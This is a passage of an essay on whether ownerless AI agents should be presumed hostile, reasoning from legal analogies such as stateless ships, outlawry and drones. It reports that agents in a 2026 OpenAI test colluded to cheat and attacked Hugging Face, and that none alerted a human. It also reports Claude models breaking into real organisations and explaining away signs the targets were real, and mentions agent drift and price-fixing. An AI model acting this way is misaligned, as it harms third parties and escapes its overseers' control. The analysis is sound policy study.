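The law restrains most businesses through people who have something to lose. An owner who might have to pay damages has a reason to check what her agent is doing, and if she doesn't, the victim can at least recover money from her. Qu and colleagues point out that injunctions, audits and compensation may all require a stable target that can hold assets and bear duties. They also doubt that liability would deter people from releasing ownerless agents, because some would do it as an experiment or out of ideology, and it may cost them very little.

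However, Qu and colleagues suggest that courts could freeze or seize an agent's funds, and also hold liable anyone who materially helped to deploy it or profited from it. The publisher whose archive the newsletter agent copied might recover whatever was in the agent's wallet. But that could easily be less than the publisher lost, and freezing only works on tokens whose issuer can block them, so victims of ownerless agents will probably often go unpaid.

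Premise 1 gives no reason to think that a particular agent is about to hurt anyone, because being unable to pay for harm is different from causing it. A driver with no savings cannot compensate anyone he hits, and the usual legal response is to make him buy insurance before he drives. Premise 1 supports something similar for ownerless agents, such as requiring a deposit before they may trade.

### Drift that nobody corrects

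An owner's instructions never cover every situation. Hu and Fangting describe the owner as the person who fills the gaps by watching what the agent does and correcting it. When the owner dies, this oversight ends, but the agent keeps changing as newer models replace old ones, its memory grows, and its market rewards some kinds of behaviour over others. Hu and Fangting expect that eventually only the behaviour that keeps the agent running will remain. They compare such agents to domestic animals that have gone wild, and point out that free-ranging cats, a group that includes pets allowed outdoors, kill an estimated 1.3 to 4 billion birds a year in the United States. The cats kill so many because they hunt well and nobody restrains them.

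The evidence for this is thin. Hu and Fangting's main real example is Spore.fun, where agents came to express different ideologies after exposure to social media, but a change of opinions is far from serious harm. Qu and colleagues assume more cautiously, for their own analysis, that an agent's main goal stays fixed while its methods change. That fits the newsletter agent, which was still producing a newsletter when it started using a leaked password. Drift can lead to crime on either account, but neither shows how often.

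Owners can also miss drift, even when they employ professionals to look for it. OpenAI's technical report on the July 2026 break-in lists warnings that came weeks earlier. In May, agents in training began leaving one another messages in a shared software store, and an internal team saw some of this. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, which responders traced to a hacking test, and on-call staff advised that the test could continue. In early July the agents' activity knocked the store offline, and responders found that agents had taken control of it. OpenAI made some repairs and resumed testing on 7 July, and the attack on Hugging Face began within days.

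Still, OpenAI could correct the problem once it understood what had happened, and by 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the main model involved. Nobody could have stopped the newsletter agent without persuading its host. So premise 2 is strongest as a claim about how long harm continues once it has begun. An attentive owner may also prevent some harm by catching small errors early, but nobody knows how many owners are attentive.

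### When crime pays better than work

Ball expects some self-funding agents to take freelance jobs, but thinks competition between them will push the price of such work down until it barely covers their costs. Crime can have higher margins. Besides ordinary theft, he imagines agents searching public data for affairs and other secrets that people would pay to keep quiet. Qu and colleagues similarly predict that an agent adjusting its behaviour to increase revenue may discover that spam or phishing earns more than honest work, even if its developer never intended this.

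There is some evidence that a profit goal can have this effect. In a business simulation, Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 found reasons to fix prices, which it had earlier called unethical. Qu and colleagues think training a model to respect legal and ethical limits can make such choices much less likely, but cannot rule them out.

Whether crime pays better also depends on how likely the agent is to lose its money. Let *s* be an agent's monthly surplus from honest work, *c* its surplus from crime, *w* its savings, and *q* the chance each month that someone freezes its wallet because of the crime. Over one month, crime pays better if:

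(1 − q)c − qw > s

Suppose the newsletter agent clears $150 a month, has saved $1,200, and could make $600 a month from fraud. Fraud then pays better only if the monthly chance of a freeze is below 25%. The agent would also lose its future income, which makes fraud even less attractive. If nobody will deal with the agent, its honest income is zero, and fraud pays better if that chance is below 33%. Ball opposes a complete ban on self-sovereign agents for this reason. He argues that a ban would deny them lawful work and push them towards crime, much as he thinks the War on Drugs made the drug trade worse.

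This pressure comes from needing money, and many agents with owners need money too. A developer who collects the profits may put more pressure on her agent than the need to cover rent and model fees would. An orphaned agent with a large inheritance doesn't need to earn anything. A defender of premise 3 can answer that the risk of prison gives a living developer a reason to keep her agent honest. That is true of developers who live within reach of a court and expect to be caught, but the risk apparently does little to restrain the people who already use AI for phishing.

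### Copies and the cost of waiting

If an agent can copy itself, a short delay in responding can make the problem much bigger. If the number of copies doubles every three days, a defender who waits a week faces five agents instead of one, and a defender who waits a month faces about a thousand. Ball adds that a group of agents could spread across dozens of cloud companies, which would make it extremely hard to dismantle. It is little comfort if such agents are rare at first, because early malware and botnets (networks of hijacked computers) also looked like a fringe problem, as Qu and colleagues point out.

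But an agent that buys its computing has to pay for each copy. Ball considers this running cost the only limit on replication intrinsic to AI. The newsletter agent couldn't afford a second copy of itself, and its copies would persist only if new ones appeared faster than hosts removed them. Copying is also an action that a host may notice, since a customer's program would be renting more servers and moving its keys onto them. A defender could therefore respond to the copying itself, whether or not the agent has an owner.

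The reply is that a host may notice too late, particularly if each copy runs with a different company. That is a good reason to decide quickly, but copying only multiplies what the agent was already doing, and a thousand copies of the honest newsletter would mostly be a nuisance. Premise 4 makes it more dangerous to overlook a hostile agent, but it doesn't make any given agent more likely to be hostile. A defender who is short of time can also ask the host to suspend the agent, which stops that copy as surely as deleting it and leaves time to find out more.

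### Who loses when the agent is destroyed

Premise 5 removes a reason for holding back, since destroying property usually wrongs its owner, but it isn't evidence of danger. It also uses "owner" in a different sense from the rest of the argument, where an ownerless agent is one with no accountable principal. Such an agent may still be somebody's property. The accountant's heirs probably inherited both the agent and the money in its wallet, even though they don't know about the agent and can't reach the money. Hu and Fangting imagine a family with a death certificate, a will and a court order, but no address to send them to.

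The hosting company also has a claim because it owns the server, and so may subscribers who have paid for issues they haven't received. Striking back can also harm bystanders. According to OpenAI, the agents that attacked Hugging Face worked partly from an account belonging to a user of another online service, and partly from a customer's application running on Modal, a cloud company. If Hugging Face's defences had struck back at the machines the attack seemed to come from, they could have damaged the property of people who had no part in it.

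On some views, destroying the agent could wrong the agent itself. Qu and colleagues find no conclusive evidence that current language models are self-conscious, and assume that they are not. That is a reasonable working assumption for a security paper, but it doesn't settle whether an AI system could have interests that count morally. Someone who thinks it could would want a better reason for deleting the agent than that it has no owner.

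A supporter of the default could accept all this and reply that these losses are small compared with serious harm, and that courts can compensate hosts and subscribers afterwards. This is a strong reply if the agent really is about to cause serious harm. But the argument was supposed to establish that danger, and premise 5 cannot help establish it. An abandoned boat is not a threat to shipping just because nobody objects when a harbour authority breaks it up.

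### From concern to hostility

The first four premises are good reasons to worry more about an ownerless agent than about an otherwise identical one with a responsible owner, and to act faster once something goes wrong. But a hostile agent is one that is causing, attempting or preparing serious unlawful harm. Inferring hostility from a missing owner requires the further premise that enough ownerless agents do these things to make it reasonable to assume the same of one about which nothing else is known.

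How many would be enough depends on what the defender plans to do. Let *p* be the probability that the agent is hostile, *H* the harm that acting prevents if it is, and *W* the harm that acting causes if it isn't. Acting does more good than harm on average when pH > (1 − p)W, which is the same as:

p > W / (W + H)

If deleting a harmless agent does as much harm as deleting a hostile one does good, the defender should be more than 50% sure that an agent is hostile before deleting it. If suspending a harmless agent does only a twentieth as much harm, a probability of just under 5% is enough to justify suspension. The same evidence can therefore justify suspending an agent but not deleting it.

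Some people would put *H* so high that even a tiny probability is enough to justify presuming hostility. Ball reports that many in the AI safety community expect self-sovereign AI to mean a catastrophic loss of control that could end human existence or human primacy. He thinks extinction is unlikely but accepts that things could go very badly. This argument is probably the most promising defense of the hostile default, because it works even if most ownerless agents are harmless.

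But the size of *H* depends on what the agent can do, and an owned agent running the same model with the same access can do the same things. If a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe justifies destroying the ownerless agent, it also justifies destroying the owned one, unless having an owner makes catastrophe much less likely. Having someone who can switch an agent off surely helps somewhat, but people disagree about how much, and both sides rely mostly on intuition.

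### Rogue agents and sovereign agents

Ball distinguishes between rogue and sovereign agents. People tend to conflate the two properties, but they can occur separately or together. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were rogue but not sovereign, since OpenAI could have shut them down. They also didn't try to copy themselves elsewhere or buy other computing power, as an agent trying to survive shutdown might have done.

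| | Someone can unplug it | Nobody can unplug it |
|---|---|---|
| **Not rogue** | The newsletter agent before it used the leaked password | An agent spread across many hosts that sells honest work |
| **Rogue** | The agents that broke into Hugging Face | A group of agents that copies itself and blackmails people |

Ball never defines "rogue" precisely, and he seems to use it in two senses. When he discusses Hugging Face, it means acting without human approval. Every sovereign agent would be rogue in that sense, because it needs nobody's approval for anything. But when he writes that some sovereign agents may contribute to society and others deserve a crackdown, "rogue" must mean something closer to "criminal". The second sense is more useful to a defender because it refers to what the agent does.

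The newsletter agent also shows that an ownerless agent need not be sovereign, since its host can switch it off. A default aimed at ownerless agents would apply to it, but a policy aimed at agents that nobody can stop would not.

Ball argues that humans should fight rogue sovereign agents and live with the rest, giving them a reason to make themselves useful. He compares this to an ecosystem, where trees absorb carbon and produce oxygen just by living. Similarly, an agent that needs income might provide cheap services out of self-interest. Ecosystems also contain predators and parasites, and Ball thinks human institutions will determine which of these ways of living works best for agents.

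This account of incentives is plausible, but it includes no evidence about how sovereign agents behave, and Ball says he is highly uncertain how much crime to expect. His comparison with drugs is also imperfect, because drug dealers kept their customers after prohibition, whereas an agent that loses all its hosts stops running unless it can steal computing power. A ban that hosts enforced might therefore work better than he expects, though he may still be right that it would mainly catch agents willing to identify themselves.

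### The break-in at Hugging Face

For the best-documented attacks of 2026, readers can check what the agents did and who was behind them. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers the largest of these attacks. METR, which evaluates AI systems, carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on hacking exercises inside what it believed was a sealed test environment. Some exercises were impossible by mistake. Agents that got stuck found a way to exchange messages, and about 1,200 of them used it, mostly to look for ways to cheat. Roughly 700 then joined the attack on Hugging Face. They took control of some of its servers and, according to OpenAI, downloaded four private code repositories.

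OpenAI's first public statement (2026) described the attack as an attempt to steal test solutions. METR found that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored, since they already had a way to produce answers. They held back those answers because they expected a check that would catch them cheating. OpenAI had never set up that check, so the answers would have passed and the agents had no need to attack anyone.

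In their logged reasoning, the agents often acknowledged that the attack was outside their assignment. One agent recognised the activity as malicious and stayed out of it. Another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to his data because it considered this social engineering. Between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none did. Some ended their own runs early to gather information for the others, so it isn't obvious that threatening to shut them down would have had much effect.

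METR's findings have some limits. OpenAI chose which dates the investigators could cover and could redact non-public information, though METR says the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions except where noted. The investigators also had to rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, and copies of that model had taken part in the attack. The investigators saw no sign that it lied, but it sometimes described the agents' behaviour too charitably.

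Hugging Face had to respond without knowing any of this. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an attack by autonomous agents and said that the company did not know which AI model they used. By then its staff had closed the security holes, replaced the stolen credentials, rebuilt the affected machines and reported the attack to law enforcement. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were involved until 20 July.

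Hugging Face could tell that the agents were hostile from what they were doing on its servers. Presuming ownerless agents hostile would have led to the same conclusion during the attack, because no owner was visible. OpenAI then came forward on 20 July. If evidence of an owner is enough to rebut the presumption, the agents stopped being hostile that day, although their conduct had not changed. If it isn't enough, because of what the agents had done, then their conduct alone establishes that they were hostile and the presumption is unnecessary.

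Finding the owner was still very useful. The two companies compared stolen credentials and confirmed that they were investigating the same attack, and OpenAI could then shut down the agents at their source. Hugging Face also had someone to ask for compensation. Finding the owner therefore helped to stop and repair the harm, as premises 1 and 2 would suggest. But having an owner didn't prevent the attack, and the agents also broke into OpenAI's own systems.

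### Claude models outside their tests

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched its own records. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that three Claude models had broken into real organisations during hacking exercises. The instructions told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that built the exercises had left them with access. Two of the organisations hadn't noticed the break-ins until Anthropic contacted them, and at the time of the report Anthropic was still trying to reach the third.

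Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target in its exercise. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public site, and 15 real systems installed it within about an hour. The third model, which Anthropic used only for research, broke into a company's application and stopped when it concluded that the company was real. Anthropic at first thought that the models had mostly been misled about their situation, and that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure.

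In September Anthropic judged the models more harshly and added a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. It concluded that the models had been reckless and had tended to explain away evidence that their targets were real. When researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in the transcript with stronger hints that the internet was real, it generally continued and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. The research model's decision to stop may have been luck, since it continued the attack in most reruns. Anthropic found no attempts to hide evidence and no goals beyond the assigned exercise.

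Opus 4.7 was much less likely to go ahead with the attack when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised it, which supports the idea that having a principal matters. A model like this may behave better when there is someone whose permission it needs. The experiments didn't test whether it would show the same restraint after its owner's death, when nobody is left to give or refuse permission.

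Other cases fit the same pattern. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet after testers deliberately gave it access. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents of agents misbehaving at all the major AI companies.

### The rates that nobody has measured

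An agent can therefore be hostile even when a rich, well-known company owns it, runs it and keeps its logs. Ownerless agents may still be more dangerous than others. Almost all agents have owners, so almost all attacks would come from agents with owners even if ownerless ones were far more dangerous.

Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of 100,000 agents have no accountable principal, and that 200 are hostile, including 20 of the ownerless ones. Then 20% of ownerless agents are hostile, compared with about 0.18% of owned agents. Lacking an owner would be very strong evidence of hostility, since ownerless agents would be more than a hundred times as likely to be hostile. Yet a defender who treated every ownerless agent as hostile would be wrong about 80 of the 100 and would miss 180 of the 200 hostile agents. By the earlier formula, a 20% chance of hostility might justify suspending an agent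 but would rarely justify deleting it. If ownerless agents were instead hostile at the same rate as owned ones, all 100 would probably be harmless.

Nobody knows which of these is closer to the truth. The available rates all come from owned models and vary enormously. In its first search, Anthropic found six runs with unauthorised access among 141,006 in which Claude could have reached the internet, or about one in 23,500. More than half of the OpenAI agents that used the message board joined an attack. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, all five leading models tested by the AI Security Institute tried to cheat in its hacking tests, at rates between 8% and 14%, though cheating in a test is much less serious than breaking into a company.

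These figures measure different things, so they can't be ranked. Because every agent involved had an owner, ownership can't explain the differences between them. The task may be one reason, since impossible exercises pushed OpenAI's agents towards cheating. The model may be another. When Anthropic rebuilt the Mythos 5 scenario as a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer Claude models.

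There is no figure for ownerless agents, and one would be hard to get because of how incidents are discovered. The Claude break-ins became public because Anthropic had kept transcripts and decided to search them. If the newsletter agent had broken into the same companies, nobody would have been reading its transcripts, and some of the victims might never have found out. A low number of reported attacks by ownerless agents is therefore weak evidence that they behave well.

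A useful study would have to find ownerless agents without relying on complaints, which over-represent harmful ones. It would then follow them for a fixed period, alongside owned agents that use the same model and have similar access and income. Without that comparison, a high rate of harm among ownerless agents might only reflect the old models that many of them run on, in which case a defender could learn as much by checking the model as by looking for an owner.

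## How law treats ships, people, animals and code that answer to no one

Nobody has measured how often ownerless AI agents do serious harm, but lawmakers have had to set rules for ships without a flag, people who refuse to come to court, and animals and computer programs without an owner. Those rules show whether answering to no one has ever been enough to justify force, and what else officials needed when it wasn't.

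### Ships without a flag

No country rules the high seas, so the law there depends on each ship having a nationality. Article 92 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea requires a ship to sail under one state's flag. With few exceptions, only that state has the power to make and enforce rules for the ship on the high seas. A ship that switches between flags for convenience can't rely on any of them, and other states may treat it as having no nationality.

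In *United States v. Aybar-Ulloa* (2021), the First Circuit explained that the flag-state system protects ships from interference by foreign navies and makes clear which state must regulate a ship and may have to answer for it. A flag state therefore partly fills the role of an accountable principal.

A warship may not normally board another country's merchant ship. Article 110 of UNCLOS, which Maritimes Crimes' *How stateless vessels challenge maritime order under UNCLOS?* (2026) quotes, makes exceptions where officers reasonably suspect piracy, slave trading or unauthorised broadcasting. It also makes an exception where they suspect that a ship has no nationality, which is a status rather than a kind of conduct. They may check the ship's papers, and search further if they still have doubts. According to Tua, in *U.S. Boardings Neutralize Iranian Regime's Shadow Fleet*, the law professor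 James Kraska stresses that they must compensate the ship if their suspicions prove unfounded.

The European Union used this power on 1 December 2026, when Spanish naval personnel boarded the oil tanker Soufia 1 in the Arabian Sea. They suspected it of belonging to Russia's "shadow fleet", the tankers that help Russia avoid sanctions. gCaptain's *EU Releases Stateless Shadow Fleet Tanker Following Landmark Indian Ocean Boarding* (2026) reports that the personnel photographed the ship's papers, confirmed that it had no valid flag and let it sail on. Article 110 does not by itself authorise a navy to seize a ship for breaching sanctions.

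Two weeks earlier, another EU mission had also boarded and released a tanker, the Midag, which was falsely claiming the flag of Zimbabwe, according to The Insider's *EU forces board Russian “shadow fleet” tanker* (2026). Legal doubts were only part of the reason. In The Insider's *EU naval mission targeting Russia’s “shadow fleet” has no port* (2026), the security researcher Gonzalo Saiz Erausquin points out that the mission has no port of its own for detained ships and depends on member states willing to pay. These releases are therefore weaker evidence of legal restraint than they first appear. By early 2026 the same mission had identified 72 ships it suspected of having no nationality and had confirmed false flags in 18 cases. The others were not necessarily innocent, but the gap between suspected and confirmed cases shows why officers need a way to check a ship's nationality before they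 do anything more.

### Whether a missing flag permits seizure and prosecution

American courts go furthest in attaching consequences to statelessness. The Eleventh Circuit's *United States v. Marino-Garcia* (1982) concerned the Four Roses, which the Coast Guard boarded about 300 miles from Florida and found carrying roughly 57,000 pounds of marijuana. The ship had no nationality, its nine crewmen were all foreigners, and nothing suggested that the drugs were going to the United States. The crew argued that an American court had no power over them without some link to the country, but the court held that the ship's statelessness alone was enough for jurisdiction. It called stateless ships "international pariahs" with no recognised right to navigate freely.

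This is probably the best legal support for judging an agent by its status, but the holding is narrower than the ruling's language suggests. The judges decided which countries could apply their laws to the ship. The crew still had to break one of those laws to be convicted, and a jury found them guilty of possessing drugs with intent to distribute.

The First Circuit reached a similar result in the case of Johvanny Aybar-Ulloa. The Coast Guard had caught him with cocaine on a speedboat, and the boat's master claimed no nationality for it. The majority treated the boat as if it were American, but added that international law still protects the people aboard a stateless vessel and that American due process requirements may also apply.

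On the opposing view, a state can prosecute the people aboard only if it has some further link to them, such as their being its citizens or their acts affecting its territory. Judge Barron, who agreed with the First Circuit's result but not its reasoning, cited several leading textbooks that favour this view. Statelessness means no flag state can object, but it doesn't follow that every other state has a claim. Just Security's *Maritime Law Enforcement on the High Seas* finds that states are divided and that both positions remain legally supportable.

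Norris, a retired US Coast Guard captain, defends the American position in *Why Do Nations Voluntarily Limit Their Jurisdictional Reach Over Stateless Vessels?* He concedes that there is no settled rule, but relies on the principle from the 1927 Lotus case that states may do what international law does not forbid. He concludes that any state may treat a stateless ship as one of its own. He may be right about what states are free to do, but his argument gives no reason to think that the ship is dangerous. A state that accepted it would still have to decide which acts aboard the ship to make illegal.

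On the American view, any country could apply its laws to the accountant's newsletter agent once its owner had died. On the other view, a country would need a link to the agent, such as being where the server is or where the publisher lost its articles. A private company that wanted to attack the agent could not rely on either view, because only warships and authorised government vessels may board a stateless ship.

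### When officials cannot confirm a flag

Under the law of the sea, a country can also treat a boat of unknown nationality as stateless. In the Ninth Circuit's *USA v. Marin* (2024), the Coast Guard asked Ecuador about a speedboat, and Ecuador replied that it could neither confirm nor deny the boat's nationality. The officers treated the boat as stateless, arrested two men and removed more than 1,000 kilograms of cocaine. As Norris recounts, the judges upheld this approach partly because otherwise no country might have jurisdiction.

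A defender who can't find an agent's principal may be tempted to reason the same way. But these two men went to trial, where their lawyers could contest what the officers had assumed. When a defensive system deletes an agent, nobody has a similar chance to correct a mistake.

American law comes closest to punishing statelessness itself in its treatment of submersibles. A federal statute, published on govinfo, makes it a crime to operate a stateless submersible in international waters, punishable by up to 15 years in prison. Prosecutors must prove that the operator intended to evade detection, but they don't have to find drugs, and such craft have few innocent uses on long voyages. Lawmakers could write a similar rule for agents built to be untraceable, though it wouldn't cover an agent whose owner had died.

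### Keeping or destroying a stateless ship

Officials who keep a stateless ship usually rely on another law as well. The United States seized the tanker Skipper in December 2025 under a judge's warrant for possible violations of American law, and Guyana denied that the ship was on its register. In 2026 the United States boarded the Tifani and the Majestic X in the Indian Ocean and later took both tankers, with about 4 million barrels of Iranian oil, through civil forfeiture, a court procedure for taking property. Tua notes that forfeiture doesn't require a conviction, so the government can take a ship without finding anyone to prosecute, though it still has to give a court a reason.

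British officials followed a similar sequence with the tanker Smyrtos, according to the Australian Naval Institute's *Dealing legally with the shadow fleet*. The ship had lost its Cameroonian registration, which gave them grounds to board it. They then charged its captain under British sanctions law with transporting prohibited Russian oil.

Destroying a vessel requires an even stronger justification. Until 2020, an EU naval mission seized and destroyed people smugglers' stateless boats in the Mediterranean. *Seizing Stateless Smuggling Vessels on the Mediterranean High Seas* finds that neither of the treaties behind the mission gave it a strong basis for seizures outside territorial waters, although ambiguous wording in one supports some claims. Even in this case, the EU was acting against smuggling, and the boats' lack of a flag mainly removed an obstacle to doing so.

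The United States has gone much further since September 2025, destroying boats that it accuses of carrying drugs. By mid-November that year the attacks had killed more than 80 people. Chatham House's *Attacks on ‘drug boats’ are pushing the US away from the consensus* (2025) notes suggestions that some or all of the boats were unregistered, but argues that this would only have allowed the navy to stop and search them, and perhaps to put the people aboard on trial. The American government instead claimed self-defence and an armed conflict with drug organisations, and Chatham House rejects both arguments. In this account, even a government trying to justify missile strikes on these boats relied on a claim of threat and not on their lack of registration.

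### How far the comparison with ships goes

A stateless ship often has an owner. The Insider found a Liberian company listed as the Midag's owner and operator. The ship's false flag hid which state was responsible for regulating it. An ownerless agent may have the opposite problem, since the country where its server is located can regulate that server. Breaking into a rented server intrudes on the hosting company's property and perhaps on another state's sovereignty, whereas boarding a ship on the high seas doesn't intrude on another country's territory.

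Ships have needed flags for centuries, and honest owners know it. A missing flag is therefore stronger evidence against a ship than missing papers are against an AI agent, because in most places an agent doesn't need papers.

A tanker can also change its flag and keep carrying the same oil on the same route. Vlasyuk and Hilgenstock (2026), in *Implications of Reflagging of Shadow Tankers to Russia*, report that many shadow tankers moved to the Russian flag after navies boarded more stateless ships and diplomats put pressure on other registries. ICDS, an Estonian research centre, points out in *Under the Russian Flag* (2026) that this reflagging removes European states' most effective legal ground for acting against such tankers.

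### Outlaws

Medieval English outlawry is probably the closest historical counterpart to treating an agent as hostile by default. If a man accused of a serious crime did not come to court, the sheriff called for him at successive sessions of the county court, normally five. If he still stayed away, the court declared him an outlaw. He lost his property and his right to sue. In the early period anyone could kill him, and lawyers said he bore a wolf's head.

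So a person could become a lawful target because he would not answer to the law. But outlawry began with an accusation, and the accused had months to appear in court. Magna Carta in 1215 forbade the king to outlaw a free man except by the lawful judgment of his peers or the law of the land. Later lawyers narrowed what outlawry permitted, and by the eighteenth century killing an outlaw was murder unless it happened during an attempt to arrest him.

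Outlawry survived because medieval kings had few officers and no easy way to arrest people who hid. Courts needed it less as policing improved and they found other ways to reach an absent defendant's property. It had also spread to ordinary civil disputes and become a slow procedure that small mistakes could undo. In 1768 the politician John Wilkes had his outlawry reversed because of a defect in how the sheriff's paperwork described the county court. Parliament abolished outlawry in civil cases in 1879 and in criminal cases in 1938, when it had long been obsolete.

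A version of outlawry lasted longer in North Carolina, where a statute let citizens kill a declared outlaw who fled after they called on him to surrender, even if no jury had heard his case. A federal court struck it down as unconstitutional in 1976.

An outlaw could have escaped that status by coming to court, at least before the last session. The accountant cannot answer a summons, and her agent cannot bring her back. But the agent might be able to answer a message itself, or stop what it is doing when a court orders it to. An agent that ignores repeated official notices about a specific complaint is much more like an outlaw than one that just has no owner. Even then, the comparison supports giving notice first, which a hostile default doesn't require.

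### Targets in war

The law of war does allow soldiers to attack people because of their status. An enemy soldier is generally a lawful target even when asleep, unless he has surrendered or is too badly wounded to fight. But this status comes from belonging to an armed force that is fighting the attacker. The attacker must have evidence of that membership, which a missing identity card does not provide.

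The rule for doubtful cases is almost the reverse of a hostile default. Under Article 50(1) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, a person counts as a civilian if there is doubt. Article 52(3) similarly requires an attacker to presume, in case of doubt, that objects with a normal civilian use, such as houses and schools, are not being used to make an effective contribution to military action. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting.

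The United States has not ratified the protocol, but in 2023 the Defense Department revised its law of war manual to require a similar presumption. Britain ratified it, but stated that the presumption about people applies only where substantial doubt remains and does not override a commander's duty to protect his own troops. States therefore disagree about how much doubt is enough, but the attacker must find some reason to think the target is military.

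A supporter of the hostile default can reply that these rules exist mainly to stop soldiers from killing innocent people, and that deleting a newsletter agent is far less serious than killing a civilian. That is a good reason not to apply the presumption about people to software. The presumption about objects fits software better, but it too protects the people who live in the house or study in the school. Most defence against AI agents also takes place in peacetime, when the law of war doesn't apply and governments have less freedom to use force.

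Soldiers often have to decide quickly, with poor information and their own lives at risk. The states that drafted the protocol knew this and still did not let soldiers treat a person of unknown status as hostile. So the speed of AI attacks does not by itself justify treating an AI agent of unknown status as hostile.

### Drones without registration

Drones are more like AI agents than soldiers are, because a defender may have only seconds to act and may not be able to see who is controlling the drone. In the United States, most drones that weigh 250 grams or more must be registered, and most of those must also broadcast a signal called Remote ID, which gives the drone's identity and the locations of the drone and its control station. Exceptions include designated areas where older and home-built drones can fly without the signal.

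An operator who ignores these rules may have to pay a fine or lose a licence, but other people may not shoot the drone down, because federal law treats it as an aircraft and destroying an aircraft is a serious crime. In 2018 Congress made an exception for the Departments of Justice and Homeland Security. Their officers may track a drone, warn its operator, take control of it, or use reasonable force to disable or destroy it. They may do so when necessary to counter a "credible threat" to the safety or security of certain protected places and operations. In December 2025 Congress extended such powers to state and local police with the necessary training.

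Missing registration or Remote ID is not by itself a credible threat under this law, but it may affect an officer's judgment. If an unidentified drone flies towards a crowded stadium and nobody responds to a warning, the missing signal makes an innocent explanation less likely. The same drone over an empty field would normally be a matter for an investigator. The test is loose, since the departments themselves define "credible threat", but it requires them to consider what the drone might do.

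This is a useful model for agents because it treats identification as one fact among several, but it depends on things the internet mostly lacks. Officers can see where a drone is heading and what is underneath it, and most drones have a pilot within radio range. An AI agent may approach many networks at once, and a defender may see only a few of its requests. A disabled drone can fall on someone, though, so a host that only suspends an agent might reasonably act on weaker evidence.

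### Feral pigs and mustangs

The law treats ownerless animals in different ways. Hu and Fangting, who compare ownerless agents to feral animals, observe that governments cull feral pigs as pests but protect mustangs, the wild horses of the American West, as part of the national heritage. Both descend from domestic animals and have no owner. Their treatment differs because of what they do and how people feel about them.

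The law does not always make force depend on individual conduct. A hunter may shoot a feral pig that has never damaged a field. But officials permit this because they have long experience of what feral pigs do to crops and wildlife, and because most people give a pig's life little weight against that damage. Mustangs are protected, but federal officials may remove them from public land when they find there are too many.

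Hu and Fangting add that the law also punishes people who abandon animals, which puts some of the burden on the last person who could have prevented the problem. An owner is responsible for harm their animal does, but the public usually bears the harm done by a feral one. Hu and Fangting expect people to defend some feral agents, as they did mustangs. The newsletter's subscribers might well object if somebody deleted the agent.

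Wildlife officials can generalise about pigs because pigs resemble one another and change slowly. Two agents built on the same model may do completely different work, and an agent can change its model overnight, as the newsletter agent did. "Ownerless agent" is therefore a much less informative category than "feral pig". Governments can also always try to cull pigs, but they can't do the same with agents that nobody can shut down. Hu and Fangting discuss rules that would let whoever captures an ownerless agent keep it.

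### Tornado Cash and code that nobody owns

In one recent case, the absence of an owner reduced the government's power. Tornado Cash is a group of programs on the Ethereum blockchain that mixes many people's cryptocurrency so that outsiders cannot easily trace who paid whom. North Korean hackers used it to launder stolen money. The US Treasury sanctioned it in August 2022, and six users sued.

The Treasury had relied on a statute that lets the government block property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024), the Fifth Circuit held that Tornado Cash's unchangeable smart contracts, programs that run automatically on the blockchain, were not property. More than a thousand volunteers had taken part in a procedure that permanently removed anyone's ability to alter the programs. Nobody could own them or stop others from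 using them, so the government could not block them under that statute. The judges recognised that criminals would benefit, but said that changing the law was up to Congress.

The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from its sanctions list in March 2025, and the following month a district court barred it from enforcing the original designation. Prosecutors had meanwhile pursued the people involved. In August 2025 a jury convicted Roman Storm, one of the developers, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on the charges of money laundering and sanctions evasion.

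The case undermines the idea that the law has no reason to hold back against a thing without an owner, since the sanctions failed because these programs had none. But the judges were interpreting one statute, and they did not find that ownerless code has rights or that the government can never act against it. They also distinguished these programs from ones that somebody could still change.

Most AI agents would be easier for the law to reach than Tornado Cash. The newsletter agent runs on a hosting company's server, and the tokens in its wallet are property even if the agent is not. An agent whose keys are sealed inside a chip is somewhat closer to Tornado Cash, though it still needs a machine to run on. Prosecutors can pursue people instead of code, as they did in convicting Storm, only while somebody involved is alive and within reach.

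### What a missing status has permitted

| Case | What is missing | What that alone permits | What force has required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stateless ship | A flag | Boarding and checking; on the US view, applying national law | A breach of that law, such as drug trafficking |
| Outlaw | An answer to a court's summons | Nothing until the court's declaration | An accusation and repeated summonses; later, an attempted arrest |
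| Doubtful target in war | Proof of military status | Further checks | Evidence that the target is military |
| Unidentified drone | Registration or Remote ID | Investigation and fines | A credible threat to a protected place |
| Feral animal | An owner | Different treatment for different species | Evidence of damage or overpopulation |
| Unchangeable code | An owner | No blocking under the statute in *Van Loon* | A different legal power |

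In most of these cases, a missing status makes it easier for officials to inspect something or apply their laws to it. Any use of force then depends on what they find. The same approach to AI agents would support letting a host or a public authority investigate an ownerless agent sooner than one with a known owner, but it would not support letting anyone who encounters the agent destroy it.

There are real exceptions, but each had a justification that a hostile default lacks. The outlaw had ignored a series of public summonses, the enemy soldier belongs to a force that is fighting the attacker, and wildlife officials had seen the damage feral pigs do. Supporters of the default could try to supply similar evidence about ownerless agents as a class. If a careful study found that a large share of them commit serious crimes, the comparison with feral pigs would be much stronger, and shutting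 them down just for being ownerless might be defensible. Without such a study, defenders who follow the default would be treating ownerless agents like feral pigs before anyone knows whether they behave more like mustangs.

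## Agent identification and registration, and what a missing identifier shows

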